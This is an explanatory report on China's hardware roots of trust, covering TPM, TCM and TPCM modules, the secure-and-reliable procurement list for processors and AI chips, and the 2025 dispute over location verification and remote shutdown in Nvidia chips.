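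OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs that outsiders can inspect. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a complete security chip that a manufacturer can use to check a computer's firmware before start-up. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is built into larger data-centre chips such as processors and AI accelerators. It verifies its own firmware, records measurements of the larger chip's other firmware and signs reports about them. The maker of the larger chip mostly decides how to respond when a measurement does not match the expected value.

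| | TPM | Secure boot | Cerberus | TPCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks firmware before the main processor runs it | No | Only with support in the processor | Yes | Yes, in Huawei's design |
| Can block altered software at start-up | No, but can withhold keys | Yes | Yes, for firmware | Yes |
| Checks running applications | No | No | No | Yes, with help from agents |
| Signs reports for a distant party | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through a TCM |
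| Who decides what is acceptable | The party that checks the report | Holders of the signing keys | The server's maker or owner | Whoever runs the management centre |

Before start-up, a TPCM does much the same work as Cerberus or Titan. It differs more after start-up, because the Chinese standard makes one module responsible for the firmware, the operating system and the applications. Western systems usually divide this work. Windows, for example, can use a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, to keep unapproved code out of the kernel, and companies buy separate security products to monitor their applications. Dividing the work gives no single component as much control, but the parts that monitor running software depend on the main processor. A TPCM on separate hardware can avoid at least some of that dependence.

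## Has China replaced the TPM in practice?

China has only partly replaced the TPM. Lenovo and Dell make an exception for servers in mainland China, where they offer a Chinese TCM or a Chinese-made TPM. But many recent Windows PCs sold in China have a TPM built into their Intel or AMD processor. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many machines use either standard.

### What servers sold in China contain

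Lenovo's server manuals have separate rules for its home market, mainland China. According to *Enable TCM/TPM*, which covers the SR630, the built-in TPM is not available to customers there. They can instead fit an adapter card that holds either a TCM or a TPM from the Chinese chipmaker Nationz. *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* describes much the same choice for the SR655. For the SD530, Chinese customers can get only a TCM, according to *Enable TPM/TCM*.

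The manuals describe what customers can install, which may differ from what they do install. The card is optional, and the SR630 also requires a separate Lenovo program to enable the TCM. A buyer who skips both steps may have a server with no working security chip.

Dell's new servers need a TPM 2.0 to ship with Microsoft's Windows Server 2022. In China, a Chinese-made part that Dell calls the "China TPM", or CTPM, can meet that requirement. But Microsoft also gave China a waiver, according to Dell's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Support for Windows Server 2022 Operating System*, so a server can ship there without a TPM 2.0.

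A Chinese-made TPM does not always work as a substitute. VMware's ESXi, which many companies use to divide one server into several virtual machines, can use a TPM to protect its encrypted settings. Switching this on produces an error on some Dell servers with a Nationz chip. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support note from August 2025, attributes the error to the chip's lack of a certificate for its endorsement key.

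The problem was the missing certificate, not the chip's algorithms or commands. Without the certificate, a remote verifier cannot tell the chip from software that imitates one. Dell's remedy is to install a standard TPM "if allowed by Chinese law". Two newer Chinese chips do work with ESXi's encryption, except in two server models, so the fault lies in particular products and Chinese manufacturers can fix it.

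### Windows 11 and the PC market

Microsoft released Windows 11 on 5 October 2021 and made TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement. Ye reported in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* that many people in China could not install it. One user of the social network Weibo complained that Dell had removed the TPM from laptops sold in China to comply with Chinese policy, and hoped for a China-only version of Windows.

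Some headlines went further, such as Windows Central's *China can't run Windows 11 because foreign TPM chips are banned*, although the article itself said only that many Chinese users could not upgrade. According to unwire.hk (2021), an analyst at the trade publication EETimes China wrote that computers on the Chinese market could use only domestic TPM chips certified by the encryption regulator.

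That account fits the rules of 2007 to 2017 better than those of 2021, and it leaves out TPMs that have no chip of their own. Intel and AMD both supply a TPM as firmware that runs inside the processor. Intel calls its version PTT, and AMD calls its version fTPM. Even under the old ban, Li and Liu noted, the restrictions did not affect firmware products. The type of module therefore makes a large difference:

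| Module | Typical maker | Did the old ban cover it? | Does it satisfy Windows 11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate foreign TPM 2.0 chip | Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Nuvoton | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware TPM 2.0 | Intel, AMD | Probably not | Yes, if someone has switched it on |
| Separate Chinese TPM 2.0 chip | Nationz | No, once certified | Yes |
| TCM alone | Chinese chipmakers | No, once certified | No, since Windows asks for a TPM 2.0 |

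Dell's account differs from the complaint on Weibo. Dell says in *Trusted Platform Module Common Questions for Windows 11* that, from 2018, most of the computers it shipped to China with Windows 10 had Intel's or AMD's firmware TPM and met the requirement. It adds that there were exceptions, depending on how the customer had configured the order.

Both accounts can be true. Some of the computers that failed were old. unwire.hk quoted one user with a sixth-generation processor, apparently from Intel, and Microsoft's list of supported Intel processors starts, with few exceptions, at the eighth generation. That computer would have failed even with a TPM. Other machines were probably among Dell's exceptions.

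In still other computers the TPM was present but locked. Acer's *如何开启TPM2.0功能*, a Chinese support page, is for owners whose model is on the Windows 11 upgrade list but who are told it does not support TPM 2.0. They enter the serial number on Acer's site, download a "TPM Unlock Tool" and run it, and the computer restarts with the TPM available. A download cannot add a chip, so these computers must have had TPM hardware from the start. Acer does not explain why it locked them. Caution about Chinese encryption rules is a plausible reason, because a manufacturer unsure about the law could switch the function off and restore it later.

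Intel normally requires a separate TPM chip in computers that carry its vPro brand, which marks business PCs with extra security and remote-management features. Wittek, a sales specialist at Intel, explained on the company's forum that Intel made an exception for countries that restrict these chips, including China. A vPro computer without the chip keeps every function except Intel TXT, which provides one of the main uses of trusted computing. TXT measures software as it starts and can prove to others that the machine began in a known state.

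Before releasing Windows 11, Microsoft also said that manufacturers could ship some "special purpose" systems without an active TPM. In *Windows 11 to Ship Without TPM Requirement for 'Special Purpose' Systems*, Tom's Hardware guessed that these were meant for countries such as China and Russia, and expected that ordinary users would not get them. According to unwire.hk, after the complaints in October, Microsoft began tacitly letting people upgrade computers that didn't meet the minimum requirements.

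The problem has shrunk as people have replaced their computers. Dell still stood by its statement about firmware TPMs in July 2024. HP's manual for a Victus computer lists TPM 2.0 as a component and a Chinese-market edition of Windows 11 among the operating systems. The manual covers many countries, so it doesn't prove that every Victus sold in China has a working TPM, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Windows 11 and its TPM are unavailable there. Lenovo tells customers that all its computers bought in 2018 or later contain a TPM chip, but its server manuals contradict this for China, so the statement is weak evidence about the Chinese market.

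For roots of trust, the firmware TPM matters more than the upgrade problems, because a Chinese household with a recent Dell PC probably relies on keys inside an American company's processor.

### How the two standards drew closer

China's official attitude to the TPM standard was friendlier than the ban on foreign chips suggests. The first international edition, ISO/IEC 11889, came out in 2009 and covered TPM 1.2 (Trusted Computing Group, 2009). It is unclear how China voted on it, but China did vote for the second edition, which covers TPM 2.0. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists China among the 23 countries that approved it, along with the United States, Russia and Japan.

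In 2015 China was on record as supporting the American-led standard, but Germany, a close American ally and home to Infineon, one of the largest TPM makers, was not. Germany's standards body, DIN, had complained that ISO never held the periodic review due within five years of the 2009 edition.

One likely reason for China's vote is that the new edition allowed for Chinese algorithms. Part 2 of the standard defines the codes and data formats that software uses to communicate with the chip. Its references, as listed by ISO (2015), include the Chinese standards for SM2, SM3 and SM4. A program can therefore request an SM3 hash from a TPM 2.0 the same way it requests a SHA-256 hash, and a chip that supports both can compute either.

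The Chinese algorithms are optional, so a TPM sold in Europe can leave them out. ISO members therefore avoided the either-or choice they had faced over WAPI. China also had little to lose, because voting for the standard did not oblige it to admit foreign chips. The Chinese regulator later borrowed the TPM 2.0 commands for its own TCM.

The Trusted Computing Group had been seeking Chinese members for some time. Its Greater China Regional Forum began in 2009, and in May 2016 the group held a summit in Beijing with TC260, the committee that writes China's national information-security standards, according to the Trusted Computing Group (2016). Huawei joined the group's board that month. Lenovo already had a seat, and the group also named a software company owned by the online marketplace Taobao among that year's new members. The regional forum's list of events runs to 2022.

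The Trusted Computing Group's *International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016) gives the summit's programme, which is a good guide to who took the TPM seriously in China at the time. A director from Nationz spoke about the SM algorithms in TPM 2.0, and Infineon's marketing manager for platform security promoted the TPM to factories, although the ban on foreign chips was still in place.

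In *Summary of 2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit*, notes on the talks, an engineer who blogs as garyduan (2016) reported that Microsoft had connected a TPM 2.0 chip to a small Raspberry Pi-style computer. The chip, made by the Chinese company Nationz to an international standard, protected the key that identified the device to Microsoft's cloud service. The developer of NeoKylin, a Chinese version of Linux, described building TPM 2.0 and its supporting software into an operating system designed to meet the fourth grade of a Chinese security standard. A Huawei speaker called the TPM chip the foundation for checking software in telecoms equipment, and suggested repeating the measurements at intervals because such equipment runs day and night.

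The conference talks show that large Chinese companies saw the TPM as a technology they could make and use themselves, but the talks are poor evidence of sales.

Eight years later, a dispute over printers ended in a similar compromise. An early draft of China's security standard for office devices required the TCM. Foreign manufacturers objected in 2023 that they would have to replace the TPM in their mid-range and high-end machines, at excessive cost. The final text, GB/T 29244-2024, came out in September 2024 and made the TCM optional, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The drafters also dropped provisions that would have shut foreign suppliers out of government purchases, and a requirement that political or diplomatic events never interrupt the supply of components.

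### Hardware that supports several standards

Manufacturers that sell both in China and abroad have a reason to avoid designing every computer twice. Huawei, for example, describes the security hardware in its Kunpeng servers as "decoupled" from the TPM, TCM and TPCM standards, so that one hardware framework can support all three. The common part is the server's management controller, so a Chinese ministry and a customer in Brazil could in principle buy the same board with different modules and firmware.

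Servers that supported both TPM 2.0 and the TCM existed before Kunpeng. According to garyduan's notes, a professor from Wuhan University told the 2016 summit that Huawei had released one in 2013. Another Chinese company, GoHigh, presented servers that supported both and used ordinary x86 processors, the kind that Intel and AMD make. These servers contained a Chinese-made module certified by the encryption regulator.

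When a server has both a TPM and a TCM, each normally has its own endorsement key and certificate, so the two do not share an identity. Supporting both interfaces lets the server's owner choose which kind of report to send, but gives a foreign bank no new reason to believe either.

### Attestation in Chinese processors and AI chips

Chinese processor designers have moved in the same direction. A full TPM or TCM implementation can sign attestation reports, so Hygon's firmware modules and the TPM 2.0 version of Phytium's chip should have that basic capability.

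It is harder to judge whether anyone outside China could rely on the reports. A driver shows that the operating system can send commands to the module, but not who certifies the endorsement keys, where a verifier can get the certificates, or how the factory handles the keys. The Nationz part in Dell's servers shows why these details matter.

Public evidence is even thinner for AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Huawei says a Kunpeng server measures its management controller, BIOS, processor, operating system and virtual machines, but does not list AI accelerators. A server could therefore send a healthy report that doesn't cover its Ascend cards.

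The server's software could record which cards it finds, but the checker has to trust that software to identify them correctly. Proving that a particular AI chip is present requires a signature from a key inside that chip and a certificate for the key. Huawei may have built this into Ascend, but its account of Kunpeng doesn't establish this, and a foreign regulator should not assume it from the server's own security features.

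### Replacement or coexistence?

Reliable adoption figures would settle much of this question, but there are none. The Trusted Computing Group counts billions of TPMs worldwide but gives no figure for China. China's register of certified encryption products lists models but not how many of each were sold. Even a total for TCM sales would be hard to interpret, because owners can leave the module switched off.

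The case that China has replaced the TPM is strongest in the most sensitive parts of the state. In March 2008, nine ministries and agencies restricted government purchases of certain products for national-security uses. Products containing encryption had to come from an approved catalogue kept by the finance ministry and the encryption regulator, according to a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy Beijing (2008). Foreign TPM chips, which the regulator had reportedly already banned, were unlikely to sell in that market.

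Suppliers of foreign technology adapted to China's standards. In *Trusted Computing Applied in OpenPOWER Linux*, Mao and Tian (2015) describe a plug-in TPCM card that their company, Teamsun, built for servers with IBM's POWER processor design. The card supplied the functions of a TCM with no other change to the server's hardware, so a Chinese root of trust would check a computer built around an American processor design. They hoped the card would help POWER systems sell in China's "high security level market".

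This does not necessarily apply to everything the state buys. NeoKylin's developer built in TPM 2.0 while aiming for a high security grade. The 2024 office-device standard leaves the TCM optional, so a ministry's printers may well follow different rules from its secure servers.

Outside the state sector, Chinese modules are better described as coexisting with the TPM than as replacing it. However, a computer without a TPM does not necessarily have a Chinese module instead. Some machines had no working module of either kind, because Intel and Microsoft both made exceptions that let manufacturers leave the TPM out.

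Replacement can also mean changing the manufacturer while keeping the standard. A server with a Nationz TPM 2.0, for example, follows an international standard but depends on a Chinese chipmaker. This may be enough for a government that fears foreign backdoors or a cut in supply, and it is much cheaper than rewriting the software. It changes a great deal for a foreign checker, who can still use the familiar commands but may know little about the chipmaker's keys and factories.

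The distinction between the TPM and the TCM may also matter less as more modules are built into the processor, as Hygon's are. The choice of processor would then matter more than the choice of module, and for many state buyers it depends on the government's secure-and-reliable list.

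## How does China decide which processors and AI chips count as secure?

China decides mainly through its secure-and-reliable list (Anke in Chinese) of products that have passed an evaluation by two state centres. The evaluators consider a product's security, who controls its technology, and whether its supply will last. So far the list seems to contain only Chinese products. A listing is good evidence that the Chinese state is willing to depend on a chip, but weak evidence that the chip can resist an attack.

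### What the evaluation covers

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center issued the first list on 26 December 2023, as Hsiao reported in *China unveiled secure list of CPU, OS, DMBS*. It covered processors, operating systems and databases. The second centre, the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center, specialises in protecting state secrets.

The centres assess both the product and its developer. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) lists core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability as the three main criteria. The evaluation covers a product from design and manufacture to supply and maintenance. "Reliable" therefore refers largely to the supplier and whether foreign sanctions could interrupt its deliveries, so a chip could do well on this measure and still leak its keys.

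It is hard to tell how much each criterion counts, because the published results give only the product, the company that submitted it and a level. Two of the three criteria appear to be mostly about control and supply. At first the only level was Level I. In May 2024 the centres added a higher one, Level II, according to He and Huang (2024), analysts at the Chinese broker Chasing Securities, who reproduced that month's list of processors:

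| Level | Processors |
|---|---|
| II (higher) | Phytium S5000C, E2000 and D3000; Loongson 3A5000 (DA version), 3A6000, 3C5000 and 3D5000; Hygon C86-4G; Huawei's Kunpeng 920 V200 and Kirin 9000C |
| I | Loongson 2K2000; Sunway SW-WY831; Zhaoxin KH-40000; Hygon C86-4G-L |

Loongson and Hygon each have chips at both levels, so the level must apply to the individual product. Chips with foreign origins can still reach the higher level. Phytium and Kunpeng processors use the instruction set of the British company Arm, and Hygon's C86 line grew out of its licence from AMD. The evaluators seem to care more about whether a Chinese company now controls the design than about who invented it. The same list had ten operating systems, all at Level I and all built on Linux, which programmers around the world maintain.

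The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center also runs a more conventional evaluation. Its *分级文档编写指南 EAL5* (2017), a guide for companies seeking the fifth of seven international assurance levels, requires a document called a security target. In it the company defines the threats its product should withstand, sets out its security requirements and summarises how the product meets them. The security target shows what the evaluators tested the product against, whereas a level on the secure-and-reliable list comes with no comparable statement.

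### How a listing leads to a sale

The list matters because of Xinchuang (short for "information technology application innovation"), China's programme to replace foreign information technology in government and state-linked bodies. A listing does not oblige anyone to buy a product, but purchasing rules refer to the list.

The clearest published example is the rule for operating systems, the finance ministry's *关于印发《操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (2023), which the industry ministry also signed. It works like this:

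1. A Communist Party or government body, from township level up, must write the secure-and-reliable evaluation into its tender. So must the public institutions that support these bodies.
2. A supplier promises in writing that its product complies. The buyer may not test the product or demand a test report at this stage.
3. On delivery, the buyer checks the product against the contract and can send it to a qualified laboratory if necessary.

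Other public buyers may leave the requirement out, which probably includes most universities and hospitals.

The standard attached to the rule also requires operating systems to support the SM algorithms and include the root certificate of China's national certification authority. A new government computer will therefore accept certificates that lead back to a Chinese state root. The clause does not require suppliers to remove foreign root certificates, so the same computer could trust both Chinese and foreign roots. Suppliers must also be able to provide source code for third-party review.

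Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that purchasing guidelines released on the same day as the first list required government departments to use only "safe and reliable" processors. That would exclude Intel and AMD. Reuters checked the first lists and found that every product came from a Chinese company, according to BusinessToday (2024).

The list also has influence beyond these rules. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) describes it as an increasingly important reference for state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They may treat it more as a safe choice than as a legal requirement, because a manager who buys a listed product is unlikely to be criticized for it.

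A separate rule favours goods made in China, whoever owns the factory. Under a State Council notice that took effect in January 2026, domestic products receive a 20% price advantage when the government compares bids. Zhangjiagang Ruijing Semiconductor's declaration form in a Shanghai tender (2026) required the factory's name and address, the share of component costs incurred in China, and whether key steps took place there, but no information about security.

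### The first AI chips on the list

On 26 May 2026 the centres added a category for chips that train and run AI models. Nine products from seven makers qualified, and Li, in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, gives the same products and level as DIGITIMES:

| Maker | AI chips listed at Level I |
|---|---|
| HiSilicon (Huawei) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
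| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

No AI chip received Level II. Some names on the list are also broad. For example, Huawei has sold several versions of the Ascend 910, including the 910C, and the list does not distinguish between them.

The most surprising absence was Cambricon, often called China's Nvidia. Enflame and Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, were also missing. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Their absence therefore does not mean that their chips failed.

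Cambricon had already received a different kind of approval. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had put AI processors on its own list of approved suppliers. Tom's Hardware says only Huawei and Cambricon were on it, while Stratfor's *China* (2025) also mentions other Chinese companies. A buyer might therefore find Cambricon on one government list but not the other.

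A listing lasts three years from publication. The AI chips are listed until May 2029, but listings from the first notice expire on 26 December 2026 unless the centres have renewed them. A server processor may stay in use for longer than three years, but the purchasing rule applies only when a body buys a product.

Approval also does not guarantee that a chip is available. Chinese designers compete for limited production at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026) cites JPMorgan's view that manufacturing capacity is a major bottleneck and reports that some suppliers were meeting orders from existing stock.

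### Other limits on foreign chips

China has also restricted particular foreign products. Some of these measures are public, while others are known only from reporters' anonymous sources.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Micron decision, May 2023 | Critical infrastructure operators | Published decision, without technical reasons |
| Secure-and-reliable purchasing rules, December 2023 | Party and government bodies | Published rules |
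| Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, 2025 | New and unfinished projects | Unnamed sources |
| Limits on Nvidia's H200, 2026 | Technology companies and importers | Mostly unnamed sources |

In the Micron case, China's internet regulator used the national security review that Chinese law provides for critical infrastructure. It began reviewing the American memory maker's products on 31 March 2023. On 21 May it announced that the products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

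The regulator did not describe the problems, so nobody outside the review can check them. Many observers suspected retaliation because the United States had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China seven months earlier. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven, since a storage drive contains its own processor and firmware, which could have real flaws. But if the regulator had found a specific flaw, publishing it after a fix would have helped other users and strengthened the regulator's case.

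In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Chinese government guidance required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. If the report is accurate, the guidance goes further than the secure-and-reliable purchasing rules, because a private company's data centre could fall under it by accepting a small subsidy. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide.

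The restrictions on the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, have changed often. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) summarizes the reports from January 2026. Beijing first told companies to pause their orders. A day later it was expected to allow commercial purchases but bar the chip from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. By 13 January officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

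Customs officials told agents that Nvidia's H200 chip could not enter China, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. One source called the instructions "basically a ban for now". The sources did not know whether Beijing wanted to block the chip, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington.

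A security motive appeared in May. The United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but they held back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*. The chips must pass through American territory so that Washington can legally collect its 25% cut of the sales, and Chinese officials reportedly worried that they could arrive with hidden vulnerabilities. The worry is plausible because American rules also require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, so another organisation handles them on the way. China had also questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in an earlier chip, the H20.

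These measures still do not amount to a ban. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why.

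### Chinese institutions still buy Nvidia chips

Purchasing records from 2026 show that parts of the state sector still rely on American AI chips. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records and found that universities and research institutes were buying restricted Nvidia chips from Chinese suppliers or renting servers that contained them (AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026).

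In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which conducts military research, bought two Nvidia H200 chips for its management school. It paid 874,700 yuan for the pair, or about $62,000 each, more than twice the roughly $27,000 per chip that TradingPedia gives for large orders. The university's cybersecurity school also rented two servers with eight H200s each to train AI models. In April, another university institute specified at least 24 older Nvidia A100 chips in a contract for engineering simulations.

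These purchases are a problem for American export controls, but they may not break Chinese rules. The 2023 rule for operating systems exempts most bodies outside the party and government, and the reported limits on the H200 allowed for university research. The records show that even institutions close to the Chinese military sometimes choose foreign chips when they are allowed to.

One reason is that many public-sector programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing software for its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. Moving them to Huawei or Cambricon chips can mean rewriting and retesting code. Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million (41%) of the 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025. This was a large share for a young industry, but most of the chips were still foreign.

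### What does a listing tell a foreign party?

The evaluation serves Chinese state buyers, who want to avoid foreign backdoors and supply interruptions. A listing helps them judge both risks. A foreign bank or regulator also needs to know whether the manufacturer or the Chinese government could make the chip send false reports.

A listing still has some value abroad. Chinese ministries will use these chips themselves, so the evaluators have good reason to look for flaws that a criminal or a foreign agency could exploit, but much less reason to reject a weakness that only Chinese agencies know about. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2017 that the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center belonged to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. A foreign government would hardly treat the centre as a neutral judge, though this link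 does not show that it has approved a backdoor. China had the same reason to distrust American standards after the NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG.

The results also omit details that a remote checker needs, such as who created the chip's keys and which firmware version the centres examined. *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), a newer specification for AI chips in data centres from the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry association, addresses some of these technical questions. It took effect on 28 May 2026, two days after the AI chip list came out. It does not mention the secure-and-reliable evaluation. Its drafters included Huawei, T-Head and Iluvatar, as well as Cambricon and Enflame, which are not on the list.

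| Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|
| A unique identifier for each chip | An identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust |
| Checks on the origin and integrity of firmware updates | Checks on firmware each time the chip starts |
| A block on returning to older firmware | Protection against physical attacks on keys and start-up checks |
| Protected storage for keys | A protected area for models and data in use |

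For one of the protections the specification recommends, a laboratory measures the chip's power use or radiation at least 100,000 times to see whether its keys leak. For another, it disturbs the voltage, clock speed or temperature at least 10,000 times to see whether the chip will skip its start-up checks. The results would be much more useful to a foreign security engineer than a Level I listing, but makers can decline both tests and still comply.

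The identity certificate matters most for attestation. To test it, the laboratory requests the chip's certificates and follows them up the chain. This feature is also optional, so a chip can meet every compulsory requirement and still be unable to prove its identity to a remote party. The compulsory identifier is no substitute, because a program imitating the chip could copy the number.

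## Why did China object to location tracking in American AI chips?

In July 2025, China's internet regulator said it feared that Nvidia could track the AI chips it sold in China and switch them off remotely. At the time, American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location verification. The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function in any Nvidia chip, and China also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to object. But the fear had some basis, because a chip's location report depends on keys that an American company certifies, and one of the lawmakers had also proposed keeping unlicensed chips from starting.

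### How location verification works

American rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so smuggling them is profitable. Typically, a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months.

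Location verification would let a regulator check roughly where a chip is. GPS would not work, because its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. The usual proposal relies on timing:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
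3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took.
4. It works out how far away the chip could possibly be.

The last step uses one formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 20 milliseconds (0.02 seconds) of sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 200,000 × 0.02 = 4,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 2,000 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Beijing.

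A chip's operator can delay its reply but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore rules out distant locations. A slow one proves very little, because the chip could be in Beijing or on a congested network in Malaysia. A sensible checker would repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

The assumed signal speed also matters. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second, so a determined smuggler could shorten the delay with a chain of microwave links.

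| Reply arrives within | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 45 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 6,750 km |

On the more cautious assumption, a 20-millisecond reply to Singapore still rules out Beijing but no longer rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. To rule out Shenzhen, the reply would have to arrive within about 17 milliseconds.

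The method reveals only a chip's approximate location, which is less than the word "tracking" suggests. One landmark shows that the chip is somewhere inside a large circle. Several can narrow the area, but they don't give an address or expose the data that the chip is processing. The method also looks fairly cheap. Transformer reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary cloud servers as landmarks.

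### Why it depends on the maker's key

A fast reply is evidence of the chip's location only if the chip itself signed it. Without the signature, a smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. Because the private key is inside the chip, that computer would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the signed answer, and the delay would reveal that the chip was not in Malaysia. The challenge has to be random so that the computer cannot store answers that the chip signed in advance.

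The landmark can verify that the key belongs to a real chip only because the maker has certified the key. Location verification is therefore a form of attestation, with Nvidia's key as the root of trust. A false certificate would let a program pass as a chip at any location.

A chip can report its location by answering a landmark's challenge without giving the landmark any control over its work. Remote shutdown requires an additional function that stops the chip either on command or when nobody renews its permission to run.

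Location verification and shutdown functions are harder to separate over a chip's lifetime. According to Transformer, a firmware update could add location verification to existing chips. Whoever controls the firmware might be able to add a shutdown function the same way, so a buyer who accepts the first update has to trust the maker about later ones.

### The Chip Security Act

On 5 May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, was planning a bill to track exported chips, confirm that they were where their licences allowed, and stop them from booting if they were not properly licensed. Foster said that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology for tracking, and independent experts agreed.

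The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act three days later. Eight House members from both parties, including Foster, followed on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text, published by the U.S. Congress, gave the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification in advanced chips before export.

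The bill included Foster's first aim but did not require a kill switch. It told the Commerce Department to study additional security mechanisms and report within a year, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation. An official in Beijing who had read about Foster's second aim could reasonably wonder whether the study would lead to a kill-switch requirement.

American chipmakers had their own objections. In July 2025 industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review. Critics of the 180-day deadline said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's processors already contained the necessary key.

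The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed rewrite from that July, extended the deadline to a year. It also changed the wording from "outfitted with" security mechanisms to "secured by" them, possibly to allow software instead of new hardware. A House committee later approved an amended version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

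### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In an AI plan published that month, the White House also told officials to explore location verification.

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors that let manufacturers control them remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20.

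Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said recent disclosures had revealed serious security problems in Nvidia's chips. It noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It did not name the experts or describe a flaw.

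These grounds provide little evidence about the H20 itself. The Chip Security Act was only a bill, so no law required the H20 to report its location. The claim that the technology is mature is partly right, since Nvidia's recent chips can prove their identity and verifying their location requires little more. But that is not evidence of a shutdown function. The regulator treated tracking and shutdown as a single danger, even though a chip can have one without the other.

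A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs notes that a company refusing to fix a security flaw can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), which would hardly matter to Nvidia. The greater threat was a formal security review like the one Micron failed in 2023.

Nvidia denied the charge at once. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). In August the company published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that such functions would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

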